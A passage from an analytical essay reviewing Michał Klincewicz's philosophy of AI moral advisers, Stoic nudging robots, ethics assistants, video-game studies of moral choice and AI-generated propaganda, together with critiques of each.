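2. If John ignores the suggestion, construct an argument that failing to report the abuse is immoral. The argument would start from uncontroversial premises and a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, Kant's ethics or John Rawls's theory of justice. The program might choose the theory closest to John's own outlook or use several.
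3. If he asks whether he should report the officer, answer yes or no and give reasons.

If John cares about morality and responds to reasons at all, he now has to face a conflict, because racism is arguably incompatible with each of these theories. He can act on the argument, deliberately reject it, or knowingly hold contradictory beliefs, but Klincewicz thinks John can no longer explain the conflict away. Klincewicz still expects John to side with his prejudice in most cases, but thinks that John now has a real opportunity to change his mind and that there is a small chance he will trust the machine more than his racist beliefs.

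It is unclear why othering, which defeated the advice, would not also defeat the argument. Someone who can exempt Chinese people from his concern for justice can also exempt them from Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. An argument may make this harder because John would have to say which difference between people justifies the exemption. But racists have always had answers to that question, and much of the proposal's promise therefore depends on trust.

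Klincewicz cites research suggesting that people judge other people partly by emotion, which is open to many biases, but judge machines mainly by confidence in their performance. They can have too much confidence, relying on an automated system they should be checking. He wants designers to exploit this "sometimes undeserving trust" so that John listens to a machine when he would not listen to a person. But confidence in a device such as an autopilot often depends on its past performance. A moral adviser has no comparable record because, as Klincewicz and Frank wrote in 2018, there is no agreed way to check whether its answers are right.

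Klincewicz also acknowledges that an artificial moral reasoner would be a "daunting" engineering project. He discussed the engineering in *Challenges to engineering moral reasoners* (2017), a chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0*. The challenges given in the chapter's subtitle are time and context.

### Is it persuasion or manipulation?

The main objection Klincewicz considers is that the moral reasoner would be paternalistic, meaning it would interfere with people for their own good. In an example he takes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, a seat belt law is a trivial interference, but a ban on mountaineering could take away part of who someone is. Beliefs can be just as central to a person's identity, and for some people these include racist beliefs. Some philosophers argue that everyone should have the freedom to fall, even if interference would make them more moral.

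Klincewicz replies that coercion takes away people's say in who they are, while persuasion leaves the decision to them. He admits that persuasion can also go wrong, and follows the philosopher George Tsai in separating rational persuasion from rational manipulation, in which someone offers reasons in a way that disrupts the listener's thinking. A manipulator might play on a person's neuroses, bury them in information or deliberately leave out relevant facts. Even rational persuasion can violate autonomy if it expresses a negative attitude to the listener or denies them the chance to think for themselves. Klincewicz says the moral reasoner does neither, because it has no more attitudes than a thermostat does and it invites John to deliberate. In a note he adds that people would have to decide to use it, which implies at least tacit consent.

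The thermostat comparison leaves out the designers, who have attitudes and built the machine to change people like John. The appeal to consent has a practical drawback, because committed racists are among the people least likely to sign up for a program that argues against racism.

It is harder to say whether exploiting undue trust counts as rational persuasion. It could, if the trust only leads John to consider the argument. He would dismiss the same words from a neighbour, but he listens to the machine, thinks the argument through and changes his mind because he finds it convincing. Klincewicz's reply works for this version. But Klincewicz also hopes that John will trust the machine "more than his racist beliefs", and that its advice may "override" his distrust of advice from people. If John gives in because he thinks the machine is more reliable than it is, a false belief about the machine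 has changed his behaviour, which is much closer to manipulation. One way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation here is to ask whether the method would still work if the machine told John that its designers were counting on his excessive trust.

The choice of moral theory causes a similar problem. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics lead to the same conclusion about John but to different conclusions in many other cases, such as whether to break a promise in order to help more people. A program that showed users only the theory closest to their own views would leave out an objection it could easily have given, and Tsai counts deliberate omissions of this kind as manipulation. It could also argue for opposite conclusions with two users. Presenting every theory would be more honest, but users would then have to choose between them, and the machine could not give a definite yes or no when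 the theories conflicted.

### Machines that ask questions

Much of the later work on moral advisers looks for designs that people would not simply obey. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from others. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she believes him, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks for herself, he has inspired her to find out. Landes and colleagues want moral advisers to inspire people in this way. They argue that deference does not give people the understanding they need for new cases, and that people who stop practising moral judgment may lose the skill. They also hold that moral enhancement must improve a person's motives, so blindly following good advice does not qualify.

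By this standard the moral reasoner is a mixed design. It gives reasons, which users can examine and apply elsewhere, but it also gives verdicts and depends on a kind of trust that encourages deference. Landes and colleagues recognise that the opposite design also has a problem with trust, because people won't think about suggestions from a machine they regard as worthless. They want users to respect the machine enough to take it seriously, but not so much that they stop thinking. The more defensible version of Klincewicz's proposal, in which trust only leads users to consider the argument, comes close to this.

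Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It has no built-in moral theory or list of values. When the user offers a judgment, it asks what the terms mean, whether the factual claims are true and whether the reasons are consistent. With John, it might ask why the victim's nationality matters and then challenge his claims about Chinese people. This would respect his autonomy better than a machine designed to win his trust. But Klincewicz wanted a machine that could tell John he was wrong, and this assistant could not do so if his racism were consistent and did not depend on false factual beliefs.

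Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose several AI mentors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. They reject a machine that delivers the right answers, because that approach assumes we already know many things we are still working out. Mentors that gave conflicting advice would avoid the one-sidedness of a program that picks the theory closest to its user's views. However, John could still choose the mentor that troubled him least.

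The psychologists Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) raise a different doubt in *Artificial Moral Advisors*. They criticise a later design by Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini, which bases its advice on the user's declared values within limits set by moral experts. Liu and colleagues argue that people do not have one stable set of values to declare. Their priorities shift with the situation and can change suddenly, for example after they watch the video of George Floyd's murder. Fixed limits do not solve the problem, since a rule against all violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker in the street. The moral reasoner avoids some of this criticism because its premises come from moral theories instead of the user's settings. But Liu and colleagues also point out that users can ignore the advice or look for a second opinion, and this applies to the moral reasoner too.

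Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, judges such proposals by whether they improve behaviour, respect autonomy, and help or hinder people's own moral skills. No single approach passes all three tests, so Berber recommends developing a variety of tools for different weaknesses. Klincewicz returned to the subject in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022), which examines whether AI could improve moral reasoning and decisions.

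Berber knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement and described all the proposals as speculative. But general-purpose chatbots can already produce the kind of argument Klincewicz had in mind, so researchers can test his prediction without building a dedicated moral reasoner. They could show two groups the same argument against a prejudice, tell one group that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did, and measure what people do as well as what they say. If Klincewicz is right about trust, the machine label should increase the argument's effect most among people who dismiss arguments from other people. If the label makes no difference, designers have no reason to exploit undue trust in machines.

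## Work at Tilburg: Stoic robots, ethics assistants, video games and AI propaganda

Klincewicz had hoped that the moral reasoner would change people's beliefs by arguing with them. Around the time he moved to Tilburg, he began to favour training the psychological capacities people use to make moral judgments. This shift began with "Drugs and Hugs" (2018), which he wrote with Frank and his former student Marta Sokólska. They wanted to strengthen the mechanisms of thought and feeling that underlie moral dispositions, such as affective perspective-taking, the ability to work out what another person feels.

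Klincewicz developed this approach in *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019), which describes robots that would nudge people towards exercises from Stoicism, an ancient school of philosophy. A nudge is a prompt or arrangement, such as a reminder, that steers a choice without forbidding or taxing the alternatives. He uses the term "moral improvement" for any method of making people morally better, including practice and therapy, because writers on "moral enhancement" mostly mean biological, genetic and neural methods.

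### Borenstein and Arkin's robots

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, and the ethicist Jason Borenstein had already proposed robots that nudge people. Their robot would accompany children at play, smiling when a child shared a toy, looking disappointed when a child refused, and encouraging children to play with others they did not know well. Borenstein and Arkin hoped to teach children to dislike inequality and parochialism, the habit of caring only about one's own group. They linked both attitudes to Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged.

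Klincewicz objects that a follower of Kant or Aristotle could endorse the same attitudes, and that Borenstein and Arkin do not show why a robot should encourage these attitudes rather than others. In a later paper, they proposed robots that would nurture empathy and encourage charitable acts. This proposal is closer to Klincewicz's own approach, because empathy is a capacity rather than a belief. But researchers disagree about what empathy is, and the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that it makes us care too much about people we find easy to empathise with.

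Klincewicz thinks capacities are a better target than beliefs because engineers then don't have to wait for philosophers to agree on which moral beliefs are right. He admits that this approach is not fully neutral, since calling a capacity morally important already assumes something about morality. He also doubts that any single capacity is the most important one for everyone. Damage to the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, brain areas involved in emotion, disrupts people's response to moral situations more when it happens early in life. This suggests that children rely more on feeling and adults more on reasoning, so a robot would have to suit its user's age and history.

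### Stoic exercises for a robot

Klincewicz takes five exercises from the Stoics: assessing how much control one has, imagining loss, preparing for and reviewing the day, staying in the present, and controlling one's emotions. In the first, people separate what is up to them from what is not, so that they waste less energy on things they cannot change. A robot could ask its user how much control they have over something they heard on the news. To prompt a review of the day, it could simply ask "have you reviewed your day?" or ask about particular events, such as lunch with a colleague.

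Imagining loss is a riskier exercise. Epictetus advised people who are fond of a cup to remind themselves that it is only a cup, so that they will not be upset if it breaks. A robot could ask, "what if your ceramic cup was broken?" But Epictetus gave similar advice about wives and children, and Klincewicz expects no good to come of a robot asking a happily married father to imagine the deaths of his wife and children. He suggests that the robot keep a ranked list of what its user cares about, and that a psychologist decide which items are suitable for the exercise.

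Although an app could give the same prompts, Klincewicz prefers a robot, ideally a roughly humanoid one, because its smile or nod can stir people's emotions. He responds to the objection that teachers and therapists could do the job as well for less money by arguing that robots can sometimes reach people whom humans cannot. In one study he cites, children with autism practised joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as someone else. Those who practised with a robot did better than those who practised with a person, and then improved with people too. Klincewicz speculates that people prone to violence might also respond better to a robot, because their hostility is towards people. He leaves open whether these advantages justify the cost.

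### How widely a person's concern extends

Klincewicz measures moral progress using the Stoic idea of *oikeiosis*, the widening of what a person regards as their own. The Stoic Hierocles pictured it as a set of concentric circles, with the self at the centre, followed by close family, more distant relatives, neighbours and fellow tribesmen, and the whole human race in the outermost circle. Klincewicz describes an "O-attitude", which means identifying with someone in a way that brings about concern for their well-being. A person might have this attitude only towards themselves, towards their mother as well, or towards every member of their species. The wider its scope, the more virtuous the person is.

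This measure has the same problem that Klincewicz found in Borenstein and Arkin's work. He asked why a robot should discourage parochialism in particular, but his own measure treats parochialism as the opposite of virtue. Someone who believes in putting family or country first would disagree. The measure also does not account for how deep a person's concern is. Klincewicz himself mentions people who care a great deal about social justice but find it hard to care about particular individuals, and they could score highly. He does not explain how to test the scope of someone's concern in practice.

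The evidence that the exercises would work is indirect. Cognitive-behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to examine and change unhelpful thoughts, has roots in Stoicism, and reviews of many studies have found that it helps with conditions such as anxiety and depression. Klincewicz is therefore cautiously optimistic about the Stoic exercises. But the therapy aims to relieve patients' distress, whereas he wants to widen people's concern for others. A person can become calmer without caring about anyone new, and imagining loss could even teach people to care less about others.

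Two later studies have the same gap, since they report changes in how people felt but not in how they treated others. *The Effectiveness of a Stoicism‐Based Educational Package on Psychological Distress and Self‐Efficacy*, a randomised trial with dialysis patients, suggests that teaching Stoic principles can reduce distress, although the patients knew which treatment they were getting. *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025) describes a design closer to Klincewicz's. Over five sessions, a robot running the language model GPT-3.5 encouraged 21 students to reinterpret upsetting situations from their own lives, and they became better at regulating their emotions.

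Arthur Bran Herbener's doctoral project at Aarhus University in Denmark, "Stoic Robots", seemed likely to provide a more direct test. The plan was to use a social robot to guide university students through Stoic exercises for their mental health. Klincewicz lists himself in his CV as a daily supervisor of the project. None of the papers with Herbener that he lists up to October 2025 mentions a trial of such a robot in its title. Aarhus University announced in *PhD defence* that Herbener would defend his thesis, by then called "How artificial therapists may work, and how they may not", on 30 April 2026. Even a successful trial on mental health would not have shown that the exercises make people morally better. Klincewicz and Herbener have also written about using therapy chatbots in mental healthcare, and Klincewicz has written about trust in medical AI, partly with Frank.

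### Flora's lunch

The designers of a Stoic robot would decide what counts as improvement. In their 2022 chapter, O'Neill and colleagues instead consider someone who wants to improve by their own standards, with the help of an "artificial ethics assistant", an AI system designed and used to improve a person's moral thinking.

O'Neill and colleagues give the example of Flora, who is having lunch with friends and discussing climate change and animal welfare. She cannot decide between local roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon and vegan quinoa. She could go wrong in several ways. She might decide to give up meat and then order the beef because it is tempting. She might wrongly believe that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon. Or her basic values might be mistaken, for example if she gives animal welfare too little weight. O'Neill and colleagues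 concentrate on cases like the mistake about carbon footprints, in which people misapply values they already hold. They recognise that if a user's values are badly wrong, an assistant that helps the user follow them could make the user worse.

An assistant could prepare Flora in advance, for example by pointing out that she sympathises more with cows than with chickens. At the table, it could rule out the meat dishes or give her arguments for and against vegetarianism. The easiest version to build would be a recommender system, like those of Spotify or Amazon, that takes its user's values into account.

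To do this well, the assistant would need detailed data about Flora's moral beliefs and behaviour, which other people would want to see. A landlord might use such data to check whether a tenant respects property, and a government might use it to look for dissidents. Patterns in the data could also reveal the likely views of people who have never used an assistant. O'Neill and colleagues therefore advise caution about highly personalised assistants until there are better safeguards.

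Flora also cannot be sure that the assistant serves only her values. Its designers decide which options it presents and in what order, and the order affects people's reasoning. A company or political group could use this to steer her deliberately. She can ignore the advice or stop using the assistant, but she would have to notice the influence first. This problem and the privacy problem are difficult to solve together, because an assistant that has less information about Flora depends more on its designers' assumptions.

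Even good advice can be a problem if Flora follows it without adequate reasons. Suppose her grandmother cooks her chicken and the assistant correctly advises her to eat it. If Flora obeys without seeing that eating it shows respect for her grandmother's efforts, some philosophers would deny that she has acted morally. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that an assistant could supply the missing reasons, because machine learning systems may be too complex for anyone to translate their workings into moral concepts.

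This doubt now seems too strong. Flora needs good reasons for eating the chicken, but those reasons don't have to describe how the advice was computed. A language model can give her the reason that refusing might hurt her grandmother, and she can judge whether this is true and how much it matters. But outside influence is harder to detect when she can't see how the advice was produced, since an assistant could give her only the reasons that suit its makers.

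People may not examine the reasons anyway. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave participants moral dilemmas along with advice from an AI or a person. Participants mostly followed the advice when it all pointed the same way, and were much less likely to stick to a choice they had already made when the advice opposed it. AI and human advice had similar effects. Wolff concludes that people use both mainly as a shortcut. This supports the concern about advice without adequate reasons, but suggests that the concern applies to human advisers too. It also casts some doubt on Klincewicz's earlier hope that people would listen to a machine when they would not listen to a person, although a strong prejudice like John's would be a harder test.

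Klincewicz returned to moral technology in 2025 with a reply, "Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities". Anti-intellectualism here is the view that being able to do something does not consist in knowing facts about it. A good cyclist, for example, may be unable to explain how she keeps her balance. If moral skill is similar, Flora would learn more from practice than from an assistant's explanations, which would favour the 2019 training approach.

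### Moral choices in video games

Video games let researchers watch people make moral choices, and could give players practice in making them. In January 2023, Klincewicz received a €287,000 grant for "Moral Improvement with Video Games". Kamyab Ghorbanpour's doctoral project at Tilburg, due to run until 2028, has the same title. Klincewicz had already worked on games with another doctoral student, Gianluca Guglielmo. They studied whether moral decisions in a game change the temperature of a player's face and, with other colleagues, whether blinking is related to skill at Tetris.

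*The Blind Gamer* (Ghorbanpour, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025) is a study of choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty-six people aged 18 to 35 played *Lost Civilization*, an adventure game about a Tilburg researcher who investigates a vanished alien civilisation. Players made eight decisions. In one, the researcher had missed a deadline, and the player could offer an excuse, admit the truth, fabricate data or not show up. After the game, the experimenters showed players screenshots of their choices, with one altered to reverse its meaning, and asked them to explain their reasons. Thirty-seven players, about two thirds, did not notice the change.

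This result fits Klincewicz's move away from argument. If people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, the reasons they give may not be the ones they acted on, and refuting those reasons may not change what they do. But the players explained their choices after the game ended, so some may have forgotten one decision out of eight. People may also remember a choice with real consequences better than one in a game.

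The findings about who noticed the switch are less secure. Ghorbanpour and colleagues report that women were about 6.2 times more likely than men to notice it, and give probabilities of 83.82% for women and 12.44% for men. These probabilities are predictions from a statistical model, and the one for women is too high to match the data. Only 19 players noticed and 24 were women, so at most 79% of the women noticed. The two probabilities also differ by a factor of 6.7, not 6.2. Because so few players noticed, any estimate of the difference between women and men is imprecise.

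Ghorbanpour and colleagues also used dictionaries of words linked to different moral values to score the players' explanations. Players who scored higher on deference were more likely to notice the switch, while those who scored higher on family values were less likely to. The researchers suggest that some moral outlooks protect people against manipulation. But players who had noticed something wrong may have explained their choices differently, which could have affected their scores. The study also did not test whether playing the game made anyone morally better, which is the goal in the grant's title.

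### Slopaganda

Klincewicz has also written about manipulation in politics. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) defines propaganda as the intentional manipulation of beliefs for political ends, and slopaganda as unwanted AI-generated content, or "slop", that someone spreads as propaganda. Slopaganda need not be false, since true stories can also manipulate people by directing their attention.

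They argue that generative AI makes a new kind of propaganda possible. A newspaper is the same for every reader, and earlier social media bots mostly repeated the same messages. A language model can write a different version for each person, based on their location, personality or past behaviour online. It can also produce far more material, faster, while refuting a false claim still takes much more effort than inventing one. Repetition makes the material more convincing because people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

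Slopaganda also exploits other common biases. People remember negative information better and more readily accept what fits their existing beliefs. False information continues to influence their reasoning even after a correction convinces them it is false. Klincewicz and colleagues expect small effects on each person but think these could decide close elections. For example, if propaganda persuaded one voter in 200 to switch sides, and propaganda for the other side did not cancel the effect, the gap between two candidates would change by one percentage point.

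Most of their evidence predates the spread of generative AI. In one case, presenters at local US television stations read out the same script from Sinclair, which owned the stations. In an earlier study by Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and others, a program searched YouTube and followed the top five recommendations at each step. About half of the recommendations reached from searches for figures such as Jordan Peterson contained conspiracy theories. These cases show that trusted or targeted channels can spread misleading content widely, but they don't show how much AI adds. On that question, Klincewicz and colleagues cite early results suggesting that AI writes more persuasive disinformation than people do.

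It is also unclear what counts as slopaganda. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Donald Trump posted AI-generated content suggesting that Taylor Swift had endorsed him, and Elon Musk posted a fake recording of Kamala Harris's voice. Klincewicz and colleagues say neither post was slopaganda, because slopaganda involves many items distributed in a targeted way. Their definition leaves out this condition, and they later describe both men as prominent spreaders of "slopaganda and related forms of misinformation". The word "unwanted" in the definition also fits badly with their claim that AI can give people what they want to hear.

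In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues examined how people use AI for propaganda in India and Taiwan. Indian creators wanted to persuade more than to deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. People working against propaganda in Taiwan saw deception as one part of a wider effort to make certain narratives look more common than they were. AI helped propagandists avoid detection and work efficiently across languages and media. These findings support Klincewicz and colleagues' claims about scale and repetition much more than their emphasis on personal targeting. They also suggest that labelling content as AI-generated would not be enough, since some creators already make this obvious.

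Several of the remedies that Klincewicz and colleagues propose resemble his earlier work. Nudges could remind people to consider whether a story is accurate before they share it. In games such as *Bad News*, players learn the tactics of misinformation by playing someone who spreads it. People could also keep a diary in the third person for a month, which appears to increase intellectual humility. Klincewicz and colleagues also propose warning people before they encounter misleading messages, and tailoring the warnings to their psychological profiles. Tailoring would require the kind of sensitive data that O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer had warned about in 2022. Klincewicz and colleagues also cite a study that found that telling people they were being targeted did not remove the advantage of targeted messages.

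Klincewicz and colleagues concede that psychological remedies are expensive and have small effects, and that research on content moderation is inconclusive. They also imagine a plugin that would discourage people from sharing articles they have not opened and recommend more varied sources, but know of none that exists. They therefore end by calling for a global wealth tax, which would reduce the power of oligarchs and pay for the other remedies. They expect readers to call it infeasible, and reply that people who benefit unjustly from the status quo often use this objection cynically. This reply does not explain how governments could agree on such a tax. If generative AI makes propaganda as cheap as they say, people would not need great wealth to produce it. A wealth tax would also do little to stop governments from spreading propaganda, although Klincewicz and colleagues say states and corporations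 concern them most.
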